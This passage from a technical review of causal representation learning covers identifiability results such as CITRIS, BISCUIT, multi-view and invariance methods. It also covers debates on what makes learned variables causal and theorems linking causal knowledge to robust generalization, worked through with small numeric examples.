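The rotated variables W1 = (Z1 + Z2)/√2 and W2 = (Z2 − Z1)/√2 also have independent noise, but their dynamics are

W1 (next) = 0.7·W1 − 0.2·W2 + noise

W2 (next) = −0.2·W1 + 0.7·W2 + noise

The true description has two arrows over time, while every rotation of it has four, except the harmless quarter turns. A penalty on the number of arrows therefore selects Z1 and Z2. The same penalty can apply to arrows from an agent's actions to the latent variables.

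The method fails if the two variables have the same dynamics, because with 0.9 in both equations the rotated description also has only two arrows. The method also assumes that the variables one wants are the ones that give the fewest arrows. If W1 and W2 were the real causes, the learner would still return Z1 and Z2, and one could not detect the mistake from the recording.

Some time-series theorems establish identifiability only for groups of latent variables, not individual ones. *Towards Identifiability of Hierarchical Temporal Causal Representation Learning* (2025) proves that each layer in a hierarchy of latent variables is identifiable as a block if the distributions over consecutive steps vary enough.

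### CITRIS, step by step

*CITRIS* (Causal Identifiability from Temporal Intervened Sequences), by Lippe, Magliacane and colleagues (2022), adds labels to the recording. Its training data consist of consecutive frames and a list of *intervention targets*, with a 1 for each causal variable that someone intervened on at that step and a 0 for the rest. For example, the list might record that somebody changed the lamp but not the car, and it need not include the lamp's new brightness.

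An encoder first turns each frame into latent coordinates, which can outnumber the causal variables. An *assignment function*, also learned, then places each coordinate in a group, with one group for each causal variable and a group 0 for everything else. A group can hold several coordinates, so an object's position in space can count as one causal variable with three dimensions.

The method separates the groups with a *transition prior*, a model of the next frame's coordinates given the current frame's:

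p(next z | current z, targets) = p(group 0 | current z) × p(group 1 | current z, target 1) × … × p(group K | current z, target K)

Each group may depend on everything in the current frame but on only one intervention target. Suppose the learner puts D + B in the car's group. Given the past, let B and D each have variance 1, and let an intervention on the lamp raise the variance of B to 4. D + B then has variance 2 normally and 5 when someone changes the lamp. The prior for the car's group doesn't receive the lamp's target, so it has to fit both cases with one distribution, which lowers the likelihood. If the group contains only D, its distribution is the same in both cases, so one distribution can fit both. Maximum likelihood training therefore favors separating D from B.

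Several solutions may still have the same likelihood, and the theorem selects the one with the most information in group 0. Lippe and colleagues give the example of a ball that moves freely inside one of two boxes. An intervention moves it to the other box but preserves its position relative to the walls. The intervention affects only which box the ball is in, so the learner assigns that to the ball's group and the relative position to group 0. Lippe and colleagues use the term *minimal causal variable* for the part that the intervention affects. CITRIS thus identifies what the available interventions can change, which may be less than the variable a person had in mind.

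The theorem also requires that no target be a function of another target. If someone always moves a ball's horizontal and vertical coordinates together, or never touches either, the data may fit any pair of perpendicular axes equally well. Interventions can still target several variables at once, as long as the variables' patterns of intervention differ. Seven variables therefore need only four kinds of time step, one without interventions and three that each target a different set of four variables. This is fewer than seven separate experiments, although the learner needs plenty of examples of each kind.

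### The ban on effects within a time step

CITRIS can use imperfect interventions because it assumes that no variable affects another within the same time step. In the earlier example, imperfect interventions could not rule out the mixture D + B because the lamp affected the car within the frame. If all effects take at least one step, B and D are independent given the past, but D + B and B are not, so the mixture can be ruled out.

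Whether the ban on instantaneous effects holds depends partly on the camera's frame rate. In ordinary video, a switch that turns on a lamp within a thirtieth of a second violates the ban. A faster camera might avoid this violation, but some relations, such as two ends of a rigid rod moving together, look instantaneous at any practical frame rate.

A later version, iCITRIS, allows effects within a time step. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) explains that it requires perfect interventions in return. Another survey, *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023), states that for every pair of variables, both versions need data that include interventions on exactly one of the two.

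*BISCUIT* (Lippe et al., 2023) does not use target labels. It assumes that an agent's interaction with a variable switches that variable between two mechanisms, as when a robot arm bumps into an object and changes its course. The method learns the switches along with the variables. The *BISCUIT UAI Poster* lists two conditions: each variable must have a distinct pattern of interactions, and the mechanisms must vary enough, either under intervention or over time.

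All these guarantees depend on assumptions about hidden variables, which are hard to check from a recording. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (2025) reports that CITRIS failed to recover the variables of a physical test system, for reasons that remain unclear.

### Before-and-after pairs

Another substitute for designed experiments is a pair of observations of the same scene, one before a change and one after. Locatello and co-authors studied this case in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020). They assume that the latent variables are independent and that only a few of them differ within a pair, but they don't need a record of which ones.

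Suppose the lamp has no effect on the car, and someone dims the lamp from 2 to 1 while the car stays at 6. Only one number changes in the coordinates B and D, but both change in the coordinates B and D + B, since the sum drops from 8 to 7. Over many pairs, only the true variables, up to relabelling and rescaling, keep the number of changes this low.

*Weakly supervised causal representation learning* (Brehmer, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) extends the idea to variables that affect one another. Its data are pairs of observations from before and after random, unknown interventions. In the earlier counterfactual example, dimming the lamp from 2 to 1 over the same grit took the car from 6.5 to 3.5, so both variables changed. If someone instead places the car at 5, only D changes. This asymmetry reveals the direction of the arrow without any record of what the person did. It doesn't rule out D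 + B as the car variable, because D + B changes in both cases, just as D does. Ruling it out still requires perfect interventions.

Keeping the noise the same is hard. To get the pair with 6.5 and 3.5, somebody would have to run the car twice over identical grit. Papers often call such data "counterfactual". Yao, Rancati and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle*, object to the term because both outcomes actually happen and a camera can record them. Photographs of a table just before and after a robot moves one cup nearly meet the requirement if nothing else moves in between.

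### Two sensors and one shared cause

Several instruments can also record the same moment. Suppose a camera and a pressure mat both register a toy car on an open table. The shared cause is the car's position, which has two coordinates, x and y. The camera image also depends on the light L, and the mat's reading also depends on the car's load W:

camera: X1 = g1(x, y, L)

mat: X2 = g2(x, y, W)

The learner trains one encoder per sensor, and each encoder outputs two numbers. The two encoders must give the same output for recordings of the same moment, and that output must retain as much information as possible.

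Requiring the encoders to agree removes the private causes from their outputs. If the light changes while the car and its load stay the same, the mat's reading and its encoder's output don't change, so the camera's encoder can match that output only by ignoring the light. Likewise, the mat's encoder must ignore the load, which doesn't affect the camera's image. The second requirement is necessary because agreement alone would also allow both encoders to output (0, 0) for every recording. Together, the two requirements force the output to be an invertible function of x and y, so the learner has found the shared block.

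Agreement between the two encoders is not enough to recover x and y separately. With the car at x = 3 and y = 1, both encoders could output (3, 1), or both could output the sum and difference, (4, 2). In either case the encoders agree perfectly and keep all the information about the position. More recordings from the same two sensors would not help, since the alternative encoding works for every position.

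With a rangefinder that measures only x, the block shared with the camera has a single coordinate, so the learner finds x up to rescaling. But y remains uncertain, because (x, y − x) contains the same information as (x, y). Yao and colleagues prove that the remainder is identifiable only if it is independent of the block already found. If the car tends to drive diagonally, x and y are dependent, so identifying y requires another sensor that shares only y with the camera.

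*Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (2021), by von Kügelgen and others, proves a version of the two-view result. The second view can be an altered copy of an image, for example with different colors, and the learner finds the block of variables that the alteration preserves. The choice of alterations therefore determines the block. If they include recoloring, the block excludes an object's color, even if the task depends on it. *Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability* (2024), by Yao and others, covers more than two views and identifies the block that each subset of them shares. Where the overlaps are small enough, this identifies single variables.

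These proofs assume limits on how private causes affect other variables. *Identifiable Multimodal Causal Representation Learning under Partial Latent Sharing* (2026) allows shared variables to cause private ones, but private variables cannot cause shared ones or the private variables of other instruments. In the tabletop example, this means that a heavier load cannot slow the car down. Exact agreement is another idealized assumption, which *Provable Subspace Identification of Nonlinear Multi-view CCA* (2026) relaxes by letting private variation add to a view-specific mixture of the shared variables before the nonlinear measurement.

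### Invariance instead of intervention

Yao and colleagues argue that many of these theorems are the same theorem. In each, some property of certain latent variables is known to stay the same across parts of the data, and the learner looks for an encoding that preserves this property without losing information. With several sensors, the property is the value of the shared variables; after an intervention on the car, it is the distribution of the lamp's brightness; and in a time series, it is the rule that the variables nobody intervened on follow from one step to the next. Yao and colleagues prove that under these two requirements the learner identifies each invariant set of variables as a block, and they derive 30 published results as special cases.

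The property has to be specific enough that it no longer holds when another variable is mixed in. Suppose the learner knows only that x is positive in two recordings. The sum x + y may also be positive in both, so this knowledge isn't enough to distinguish x from x + y.

The condition can be hard to meet. Yao and colleagues also conclude that, given the causal order, one imperfect intervention on each variable is enough to recover all variables separately. The tabletop rule D := 3B + U2 appears to be a counterexample. A steadier lamp and a weaker motor are imperfect interventions on the two variables, and D + B fits both as well as D does. The conclusion can therefore hold only where the condition excludes such mixtures, which it does not do in this simple linear case.

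To test whether the invariance has to come from a real intervention, Yao and colleagues invented a "nintervention", which makes no causal sense. If the lamp moves the car and the car rings a bell, a nintervention on the car places it at random, while the bell keeps ringing as if the car were still where the lamp had sent it. No physical action does this, but the distributions of brightness and loudness remain the same. In a simulated chain of three variables, the learner recovered the first and last with an R² (the share of variance explained) of about 0.86 and 0.87, but the R² for the middle variable was only 0.07. This small proof of concept used one graph with a very weak first link, but the result agrees with the theorem.

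The unification leaves out part of the work on time series. Nonlinear ICA with auxiliary variables relies on differences between distributions, and mechanism sparsity relies on a graph with few arrows, so neither fits directly into a theorem about what stays the same.

### What remains of the word "causal"

The invariance theorem does not distinguish a cause from any other shared quantity. If the camera and the mat both timestamp their recordings, the shared block contains the clock reading as well as the car's position. Yao and colleagues point out that the "interventions" in time-series methods also fit the standard definitions badly. Unlike ordinary interventions, they don't redraw the noise, and the untouched variables may drift in the meantime, which a counterfactual would not allow.

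Finding the graph still requires causal assumptions. Once the learner has the separate variables, it needs interventions or a restriction on the form of the mechanisms to determine the arrows' directions. Yao and colleagues also keep causality as the language for describing the system and stating which of its properties should stay the same. They consider a learned model true if it correctly predicts the effects of actions that people observe in practice. An identifiability proof based on invariance does not establish this, so researchers have to test it by acting on the system.

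The data regimes compare as follows:

| Data | What the learner can identify | Price | Realistic source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time series with changing noise | Each variable, up to relabelling and rescaling | Independence given the past or the segment, and changes in different proportions | Laboratory instruments that record distinct phases of an experiment |
| Time series with sparse dynamics | Each variable, if the true graph is sparse and the dynamics differ | No way to check that the real causes are the sparse ones | Video of objects that rarely touch |
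| Time series with known targets (CITRIS) | The part of each variable that interventions change | Target labels and no effects within a time step | Robot logs that list each command |
| The same, with effects within a step (iCITRIS) | The same parts, despite effects within a step | Target labels and perfect interventions | Automated equipment whose controller overrides single settings |
| Time series with unlabelled interactions (BISCUIT) | Each variable and when the agent affects it | Two mechanisms per variable and distinct interaction patterns | Video of a robot arm with a record of its movements |
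| Before-and-after pairs | Each variable and, with perfect interventions, the graph | Everything the action doesn't affect must stay the same, including noise | Photographs of a workbench around a single robot action |
| Several simultaneous views | Shared blocks, and single variables where overlaps isolate them | Synchronized sensors that register the same shared causes | A camera, a pressure mat and a rangefinder on one test bench |

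## Formal arguments about what makes a learned variable causal

Most of the proofs about interventions assume that each environment changes known or unknown latent variables in a well-defined way. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) states that changing one learned factor should correspond to changing one underlying causal factor. Checking this requires acting on the system and deciding which variable the action changed. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, argue that researchers usually leave this decision implicit, and that a causal model makes no testable predictions without it.

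### An attempt to set B to 5

Their example is a conversation between two researchers. Omar has measured two quantities, A and B, which are jointly normal with mean 0. A has variance 1, B has variance 2, and their covariance is 1. He is sure that they have no hidden common cause, but he doesn't know which one causes the other. Two models fit his data equally well:

A → B: A has variance 1, and B := A + noise of variance 1

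B → A: B has variance 2, and A := B/2 + noise of variance 1/2

Sofia believes the first model. She tells Omar to set B to 5 and predicts that A will keep its old distribution, whereas the second model predicts that A will have mean 2.5 and variance 0.5. On Omar's first attempt, B still varies, so they agree that he did something other than set B to 5. On his second, B is always 5, but A is always 1. Sofia objects that he intervened on A as well, and tells him to change only B. On his third, B is always 5 and A has its old distribution, and Sofia says this proves her right.

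But Sofia accepted an action as "setting B to 5" only when the result matched her prediction. Someone who believed B → A could have rejected the third attempt for the same reason and asked Omar to keep trying until A had mean 2.5.

Jørgensen and colleagues separate actions from interventions. An action is something somebody does in the world, and it produces a distribution of raw data, whereas an intervention changes mechanisms only in a model. An *interpretation* is a rule for which actions count as which interventions. A model is *interventionally valid* under an interpretation if, whenever an action counts as an intervention, the observed distribution matches the model's distribution for that intervention.

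### The impossibility result

One might expect a reasonable interpretation to meet four requirements:

1. If an action produces exactly the distribution that the model gives for an intervention, it counts as that intervention.
2. An action does not count as two interventions with different predicted distributions.
3. Whether an action counts as an intervention does not depend on which other interventions the model includes.
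4. An action that creates dependencies ruled out by the graph does not count as any intervention.

Jørgensen and colleagues prove that these requirements lead back to Sofia's reasoning. Suppose an action counts as setting B to 5. Its distribution is compatible with the graph by requirement 4, so some intervention in the model reproduces it exactly, though that intervention may have to replace every mechanism. If we add this intervention to the model's list, the action counts as the new intervention by requirement 1 and still counts as setting B to 5 by requirement 3. Requirement 2 then implies that the model predicts the same distribution for both interventions. The action therefore counted as setting B to 5 only because the model's prediction for setting B to 5 was correct.

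The proof works for any intervention and any action that changes the data. Under this circular interpretation, a prediction can't fail, because anyone who gets a different result has by definition performed a different intervention. Every model that fits the undisturbed data, including both of Omar's, therefore passes every interventional test, and the direction of the arrow has no testable consequences.

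### Two readings under which a model can fail

One solution is to count actions only as perfect interventions. Any variable the intervention leaves alone must still depend on its causes or, if it has none, keep its old distribution. This violates requirement 1, because an action that behaves exactly like an imperfect intervention no longer counts as one. A model can then fail if some action behaves like a perfect intervention on one variable and an imperfect intervention on another.

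The single-variable reading fails requirement 2 instead. It counts an action as an intervention on B if B now follows the new mechanism rather than the old one, whatever happened to A. An action that changes the mechanisms of both A and B therefore counts as an intervention on A, on B and on the pair, and the model makes a different prediction for each. A model avoids this problem if every action behaves like an intervention on one variable, but it can fail if even one action changes two mechanisms.

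Omar's last two attempts show how much the choice matters. The table adds an action that raises the mean of A by 1 and lets B follow:

| Result of the action | Model | Circular | Perfect only | Single-variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 1, B = 5 | A → B | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| A = 1, B = 5 | B → A | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| A as before, B = 5 | A → B | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| A as before, B = 5 | B → A | Passes | Passes | Fails |
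| A raised by 1, B follows | A → B | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| A raised by 1, B follows | B → A | Passes | Fails | Fails |

The perfect-only reading is surprisingly lenient. With B fixed at 5, A can't vary with B, so a defender of B → A can still claim that Omar cut A off from its cause at the same time. The single-variable reading is so strict that it rules out even the correct model after the second attempt, because Omar changed two things at once.

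### What follows for learned variables

A learner can identify the latent variables and still have an invalid model. In a counterexample by Jørgensen and colleagues, A causes B, both have variance 1, and their correlation is 1/2. The learner gets undisturbed data, data from an environment where A has mean 1, and data from an environment where B does not depend on A and has mean 1. If the mixing is linear, this setup satisfies the assumptions of a theorem by Squires and colleagues, so the learner recovers both variables and the arrow from A to B. An action then raises both means to 1 and changes nothing else. Under either non-circular reading, this counts as raising A by 1, so the model predicts that B has mean 0.5, but its mean is actually 1.

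The theorem concerns the environments in the training data, but validity depends on every action someone might take. Jørgensen et al. conclude that CRL also needs assumptions about the whole set of possible actions. This matters for robustness because a model that has recovered the right variables can still give wrong predictions for a new kind of action.

They then define a causal representation as one that has a valid model, relative to a chosen interpretation and set of interventions. Under this definition, there is no unique true representation. If every action affects a single variable, relabelled and rescaled versions of the latent variables are just as causal as the originals. Von Kügelgen and colleagues had held that arbitrary units rule out exact predictions. Jørgensen and his co-authors think this claim may be too strong, because "setting the coordinate to 3" can mean any action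 after which the encoder outputs 3, and the model can still predict what else happens.

The definition also admits useless representations. An encoder that outputs 0 for every image qualifies, so researchers need further criteria, such as keeping most of the information or including only interventions that people can carry out.

### Total cholesterol and the problem of granularity

Researchers once treated total cholesterol as an important cause of heart disease and tested this with diets that raised or lowered it. Some experiments found that higher total cholesterol increased heart disease, while others found that it reduced it. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) explains the conflict. Total cholesterol combines low-density lipoprotein (LDL), which raises the risk of heart disease, with high-density lipoprotein (HDL), which lowers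 it, so two diets can raise the total equally and have opposite effects.

Jørgensen and colleagues put stylized numbers on this. LDL and HDL are independent with variance 1, and a heart-disease score equals 2·LDL − HDL plus noise. In undisturbed data, the score rises by 0.5 on average for each unit of total cholesterol. Three diets that each raise the total by 1 have these effects:

| Diet | Predicted change in score | Actual change |
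|---|---|---|
| LDL up by 1 | +0.5 | +2 |
| HDL up by 1 | +0.5 | −1 |
| Both up by 0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |

Under the single-variable reading, no causal model of total cholesterol and heart disease is valid for these actions, whichever way the arrow points. The simple model remains valid under the circular reading, because only the third diet counts as an intervention on total cholesterol.

If every available diet raised both components of total cholesterol equally, the total would be a good causal variable, and a model built on it would predict each diet's effect correctly. The model would fail only when someone introduced a drug that acts on LDL alone. The "minimal causal variables" of CITRIS depend on the available interventions in the same way. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) describes a 2025 method by Li and co-authors that uses before-and-after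 pairs to find latent variables the data cannot distinguish, and merges them into one higher-level variable.

Splitting total cholesterol into LDL and HDL may not be enough either. *Causal discernment and the direction of clinical research* (2026) describes a study design to test whether lowering LDL itself raises the risk of diabetes or whether increased uptake of cholesterol through LDL receptors does. If uptake is the cause, two drugs that lower LDL by the same amount could differ in their effect on diabetes. The benefit of HDL is also in doubt. *A Latent Mixture Model for Heterogeneous Causal Mechanisms in Mendelian Randomization* (2020) notes that trials of drugs that raise HDL showed little or no cardiovascular benefit.

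### Causal abstraction

*Causal abstraction* is the theory of when a coarse causal model is faithful to a detailed one. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* gives the example of replacing a hundred yes-or-no votes on a law with the total. This groups variables, since a hundred votes become one number, and values, since many voting patterns give a total of 60. The coarse model is faithful if intervening on the votes and then counting gives the same result as intervening on the total. This holds if whether the law passes depends only on the count. Total cholesterol does not meet this condition, because different ways of reaching the same total lead to different outcomes.

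Abstraction also applies to theorems that guarantee recovery only of blocks of mixed variables. Zaghw and colleagues prove that an intervention on a whole block keeps its meaning under a change of coordinates between learners, as long as the change stays within blocks, up to reordering. Mixing two blocks can destroy that meaning. For example, if a learner represents the toy car and the lamp as D + B and B, setting D to 5 means setting the first coordinate to 5 plus the current value of the second, rather than to a fixed value.

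Even with the right blocks, one high-level intervention can have many low-level versions. In a synthetic experiment, Zaghw and colleagues had to add a rule for choosing among them, and they used the version closest to the current state. They transferred edits from one autoencoder to four others with a normalized error of at most about 0.012, after discarding six autoencoders that reconstructed the data poorly. The theorem takes the blocks and the coarse model as given and doesn't show how to find them.

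Jørgensen and colleagues object that abstraction only postpones the question of interpretation. It defines an action on a high-level variable in terms of an intervention on low-level variables, but someone must then say which actions count as the low-level intervention, and the same question arises at each lower level. They make an exception for artificial neural networks, where researchers can set the activations directly.

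### What an experimental protocol can settle

Laboratories routinely test causal claims without a theory of interpretation. A trial protocol specifies the drug, the dose and the assay before anybody sees the outcome. Under such a protocol, Sofia would have had to specify Omar's intervention on B in advance. Jørgensen and colleagues accept that successful science works this way, through protocols, background knowledge and convention. Some abstraction research explicitly restricts interventions in a similar way. *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (2026) considers only those that are "scientifically meaningful or practically feasible".

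A protocol in effect picks out one ordinary way to perform an intervention. Suppose a study pays people to smoke a pack of cigarettes over a week, and they also start exercising to protect their hearts. Most people would say the study no longer measures the effect of smoking, because there was a simpler way to make the participants smoke. Jørgensen and colleagues turn this into a third reading, in which only the simplest suitable action counts as the intervention. The model doesn't determine which action is simplest, so this reading needs a standard of simplicity from outside it.

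Whether a model that distinguishes only left from right predicts rewards correctly can depend on how going left is carried out. In one example, a row has six positions, three on the left and three on the right. The middle of the three left positions gives a reward of −1, and the other two give +1. The model predicts a reward of +1 on the left with probability 2/3. This is correct if the simplest way of going left is to pick a left position at random. If the simplest way is to walk to the nearest left position, which is the middle one, the reward is always −1.

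For learned variables, the protocol reply works best when the actions existed before the representation did. A robot log that records "lamp command sent" identifies an action without reference to the encoder, so a failed prediction about the lamp coordinate is informative, although it doesn't show whether the model or the link between the command and the coordinate was wrong. The reply is much weaker for a coordinate that nobody has named. There is no convention for "changing coordinate 7 only", and if the experimenter uses the encoder's output to decide whether an action did that, Sofia's circle can return.

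### Representations as measurements

In *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?*, Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025) propose a more modest standard. They treat a learned representation as a measuring instrument for latent causal variables, and call it *causally valid* for a particular calculation if replacing the true variables with the learned ones gives the same answer.

A causal analysis may require less or more than identifying each variable separately. Adjusting for a common cause of a treatment and an outcome means comparing cases in which the cause has the same value. Any invertible distortion of the cause leaves the same cases matched, and several common causes can stay mixed in one block. Estimating an average effect on a learned outcome, however, requires the outcome's actual units. *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (2026) raises the related problem that a cutoff between "low"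 and "high" on a continuous latent variable shifts when the scale changes. It proposes learning discrete categories from the start.

Yao and colleagues also criticize the usual scores. R² measures how well one can predict a variable, and causally related variables predict each other. On the tabletop, an encoder that outputs only the lamp's brightness has an R² of 0.9 for the car's distance. The *mean correlation coefficient* (MCC) matches each learned coordinate to a true variable and averages the absolute correlations. They claim that the MCC equals 1 for certain linear mixtures. That claim is too strong in general, but the MCC can come very close to 1. With D := 3B + U2, the mixture D + B has a correlation of 0.997 with D.

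The proposed alternative, T-MEX, tests whether a learned coordinate still depends on a true variable once all the other true variables are known. If the coordinate is the sum D + B, it still varies with B when D is known, so the test can detect the mixture. The score is the number of test results that differ from the intended pattern, so lower is better. Computing it requires samples with known values of the true variables.

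In a simulation, Yao and colleagues used a learned variable to adjust for a common cause, Z1, when estimating the effect of one observed variable on another. They compared a well-trained encoder with a copy into which they had deliberately mixed two other variables:

| Encoder | T-MEX | R² for Z1 | R² for the other two variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well trained | 0.12 | 0.998 | 0.75 and 0.80 |
| Deliberately mixed | 2.00 | 0.94 | 0.54 and 0.66 |

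The mixed encoder seems to contain less of the other two variables than the good one when judged by R², but T-MEX ranked the encoders correctly and tracked the error in the estimated effect. Yao and colleagues trained 2,400 models to recognize grooming in videos of ants from a randomized experiment, and examined those with accuracy above 80%. The models that failed the T-MEX test had significantly larger errors in the estimated effect of the treatment on grooming (p = 0.0047).

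Neither experiment required intervening on a learned variable. The simulation used the learned variable only for adjustment, and the treatment in the ant study was a randomly assigned physical exposure. This avoids much of the problem that Jørgensen and colleagues raise, but only for variables that people want to observe. If they want to change a learned variable, someone still has to specify which action counts as changing it.

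## Theorems linking causal knowledge to robust generalization

Recovering the latent variables does not guarantee good predictions in a new environment, so separate theorems are needed to link causal knowledge to robustness. Some show what knowing the causes guarantees about prediction, and others show what an agent must know if it can cope with changes in its environment.

### When the causal rule has the lowest worst-case error

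Calling a rule robust only makes sense relative to a list of possible changes. Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2020), in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, describe such a list as a set of interventions on a structural causal model. Each intervention gives a prediction rule some mean squared error, and the rule's *worst-case risk* is the largest of these errors:

worst-case risk of g = sup over interventions i of E_i[(Y − g(X))²]

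A rule with the smallest possible worst-case risk is *minimax*.

Let Y := f(X) + noise, where the noise has mean 0. If the set of test environments contains every intervention on the inputs X and none on Y or its noise, the causal function f is minimax, meaning that it has the lowest worst-case mean squared error. Interventions on X do not change the noise, so the error of f equals the noise variance in every environment. Any other rule g differs from f at some input x, and under an intervention that sets X to x, its error is the noise variance plus (f(x) − g(x))². The argument still works if a hidden variable affects both X and Y, because setting X removes the hidden variable's effect on X.

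It does rely on extreme interventions, though. Take the chain V1 → Y → V2 from the opening section, and suppose that V2's equation can gain a constant of at most c in either direction. The best linear rule is then a compromise, (1 − w)·V1 + w·V2, with w = 1/(2 + c²):

| Largest shift c | Weight w on V2 | Worst-case error of this rule | Error of V1 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0.67 | 1 |
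| 3 | 1/11 | 0.91 | 1 |
| 10 | 1/102 | 0.99 | 1 |

The causal rule is the limiting case for unbounded shifts. If shifts never exceed 1, its error is 50% higher than it needs to be. Christiansen and colleagues acknowledge the objection that causal methods are too conservative in such cases and cite anchor regression, a linear method that is optimal for a bounded set of interventions.

Their framework also excludes direct interventions on Y. For example, a hospital intervenes on Y when it changes its criteria for a diagnosis. A model that predicts the diagnosis from its causes can then make errors, no matter how accurately it has learned those causes.

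Hidden common causes create a further problem. Let H be unobserved, and let all noise terms be independent with mean 0 and variance 1:

H := N0

X := H + N1

Y := X + H + N2

The causal coefficient of X is 1. Least squares gives 1.5, because a high X is also evidence of a high H. So a learner that regresses Y on its only observed direct cause doesn't find the causal rule. Here is how three rules perform:

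| Change after training | Error of X | Error of 1.5·X | Error of 2·X |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Someone sets X at random with variance 100 | 2 | 27 | 102 |
| H rises by 5 | 27 | 7.75 | 2 |

If someone might set X, the causal rule is the safe choice. If the hidden variable H shifts instead, the causal rule is the worst of the three. The rule 2·X is then the safest because its error, N2 − N1, does not include H. Choosing a robust rule therefore requires knowing what is likely to change, as well as the direct cause and its exact effect.

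Jalaldoust and Bareinboim (2026), in *Abduction—Deduction Entanglement*, study the case where the hidden variable shifts. In their example, panels of people answer moral questions, and each person's values affect both which questions they engage with and how they answer. A new panel with a different mix of values changes the overall relation between question and answer. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim assume that the only stable relation is how people with given values answer a given question. The training data then narrow down the correct predictions for the new panel but don't fully determine them, so the learner trains against an adversary that picks the worst distribution still compatible with the data. In theory, with ideal optimization, this gives the minimax rule without identifying the hidden values.

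### Invariant risk minimization

The best-known attempt to find robust rules without a causal graph is *invariant risk minimization* (IRM), which Arjovsky and co-authors proposed in 2019. IRM searches for features of the input for which the same predictor is optimal in every training environment. These features are meant to reflect the causes of Y.

IRM can fail to find the causal rule when there are too few environments. Suppose that Y has a cause V1 and two effects, V2 := Y + noise and V3 := Y + noise. The noise variances are 1 and 3 in the first environment and 3 and 1 in the second. The relation of each effect to Y changes, but the sum V2 + V3 equals 2Y plus noise of variance 4 in both environments. Adding the sum to V1 as a predictor lowers the training error and keeps the optimal predictor the same across environments, so IRM selects this over the causal rule. If someone later sets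 V2 to 10, the predictions fail. A third environment with both variances at 1 would have shown that the sum's relation to Y can change, because its noise variance there is only 2.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski generalized the point in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020), showing that in their linear model IRM can fail this way unless there are more environments than non-causal feature dimensions. IRM also assumes that an invariant set of features exists, but there may be none when there are hidden common causes. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim add that methods in this family have not consistently outperformed ordinary training on standard benchmarks.

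### Correct variables and missing data

Suppose a learner has recovered the lamp's brightness B and the car's distance D exactly, with each coded as 0 or 1. Its training frames include a dim lamp with a near car, a bright lamp with a near car and a dim lamp with a far car, but never a bright lamp with a far car. It has to predict some outcome Y, which was 0, 3 and 2 in those three cases. Every rule of the form

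Y = 3B + 2D + k·B·D

fits the training data perfectly. For the missing combination it predicts 5 + k, and k can be any number.

A decoder that turns B and D back into an image has the same gap. It could output grey noise for a bright lamp and a far car and still have zero training error, because no training frame combines the two. The encoder might also fail on such a frame. Identifiability theorems determine the coordinates only in the region that the data cover, so extrapolation needs a further assumption about how the model behaves outside it.

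One such assumption is additivity, which Lachapelle and co-authors analyzed in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation* (2023). An additive decoder builds an image by summing one partial image per group of latent variables. This forces k to be 0, and the three combinations in the data then fix the fourth:

g(1, 1) = g(1, 0) + g(0, 1) − g(0, 0)

The learner thus needs to see the values of each factor, but not all their combinations. The paper's experiments confirmed that additivity was crucial. Additivity suits scenes whose objects occupy separate pixels. It fails on the tabletop because a bright lamp also lights the car, and an additive decoder would render the far car as it looks under a dim lamp.

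### Extrapolating to new actions

Saengkyongam, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Representations for Intervention Extrapolation*, make an assumption about actions instead. Their model has observed actions A, latent variables Z, observations X and an outcome Y:

Z := M·A + V

X := g(Z)

Y := ℓ(Z) + U

Regressing the outcome Y on the action A is not enough to predict the average outcome of an action outside the training range. Saengkyongam and colleagues prove that two models can agree on the average outcome of every action within that range and disagree outside it.

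The problem is solvable because the actions affect the latent variables linearly and the noise V can take any value, which means the training data eventually cover every value of Z. For example, let A be a control voltage that stays between 0 and 1 during training, with Z := 2A + V, standard normal V and ℓ(Z) = Z². Because V sometimes pushes Z far beyond 2, the learner can estimate ℓ at large values too. To predict the outcome at a voltage of 3, it averages ℓ(6 + V) over V, which gives 36 + 1 = 37. The method also allows V and U to be dependent, in which case the learner computes V as Z − M·A and includes it as an extra input when estimating ℓ.

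Since Z is hidden, the learner must first recover it by searching for an encoding whose average is linear in the actions A. An encoder that outputs Z³ fails this test, because the average of Z³ is 8A³ + 6A. The linearity requirement identifies Z up to an affine transformation, so the learned variables may be linear mixtures of the true ones plus constants. Saengkyongam and colleagues prove that this is enough to predict the effects of new actions. The nonparametric theorem of von Kügelgen and co-authors gives nearly the opposite guarantee, because it separates the variables but allows an arbitrary nonlinear rescaling of each one. Linear mixing does not harm prediction in this setting, although nonlinear rescaling does, so generalization does not always require separating every variable.

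The guarantee assumes unlimited data. In the example, Z reaches 6 during training only when V is at least 4, which happens at most about once in 30,000 runs. The model must also have at least as many action variables as latent variables. Saengkyongam and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data, where it predicted the effects of unseen actions. They consider only interventions on A, because they regard direct interventions on latent variables as inherently ill-defined. This avoids much of the interpretation problem that Jørgensen and co-authors raised.

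Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Modulation Models*, look for a condition that covers many such results. In their framework, an attribute such as a dose or an environment label sets the distribution of the latent variables, which produce the observations. For each attribute, they take the log-density of the latent variables relative to a reference attribute, which removes everything the two settings share. If two models agree on all the observed attributes, some change of latent coordinates turns one into the other. The models also agree at a new attribute exactly when that same change of coordinates matches their log-density differences there.

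This doesn't happen automatically. If a model lets the effect of a dose be any function of the dose, data on doses 1 and 2 imply nothing about dose 3. Yi and colleagues therefore add structure that ties new attributes to old ones. Suppose one dataset has a new bulb and another has a weaker motor. The two interventions change different mechanisms, so the log-density difference for both together is the sum of the separate differences:

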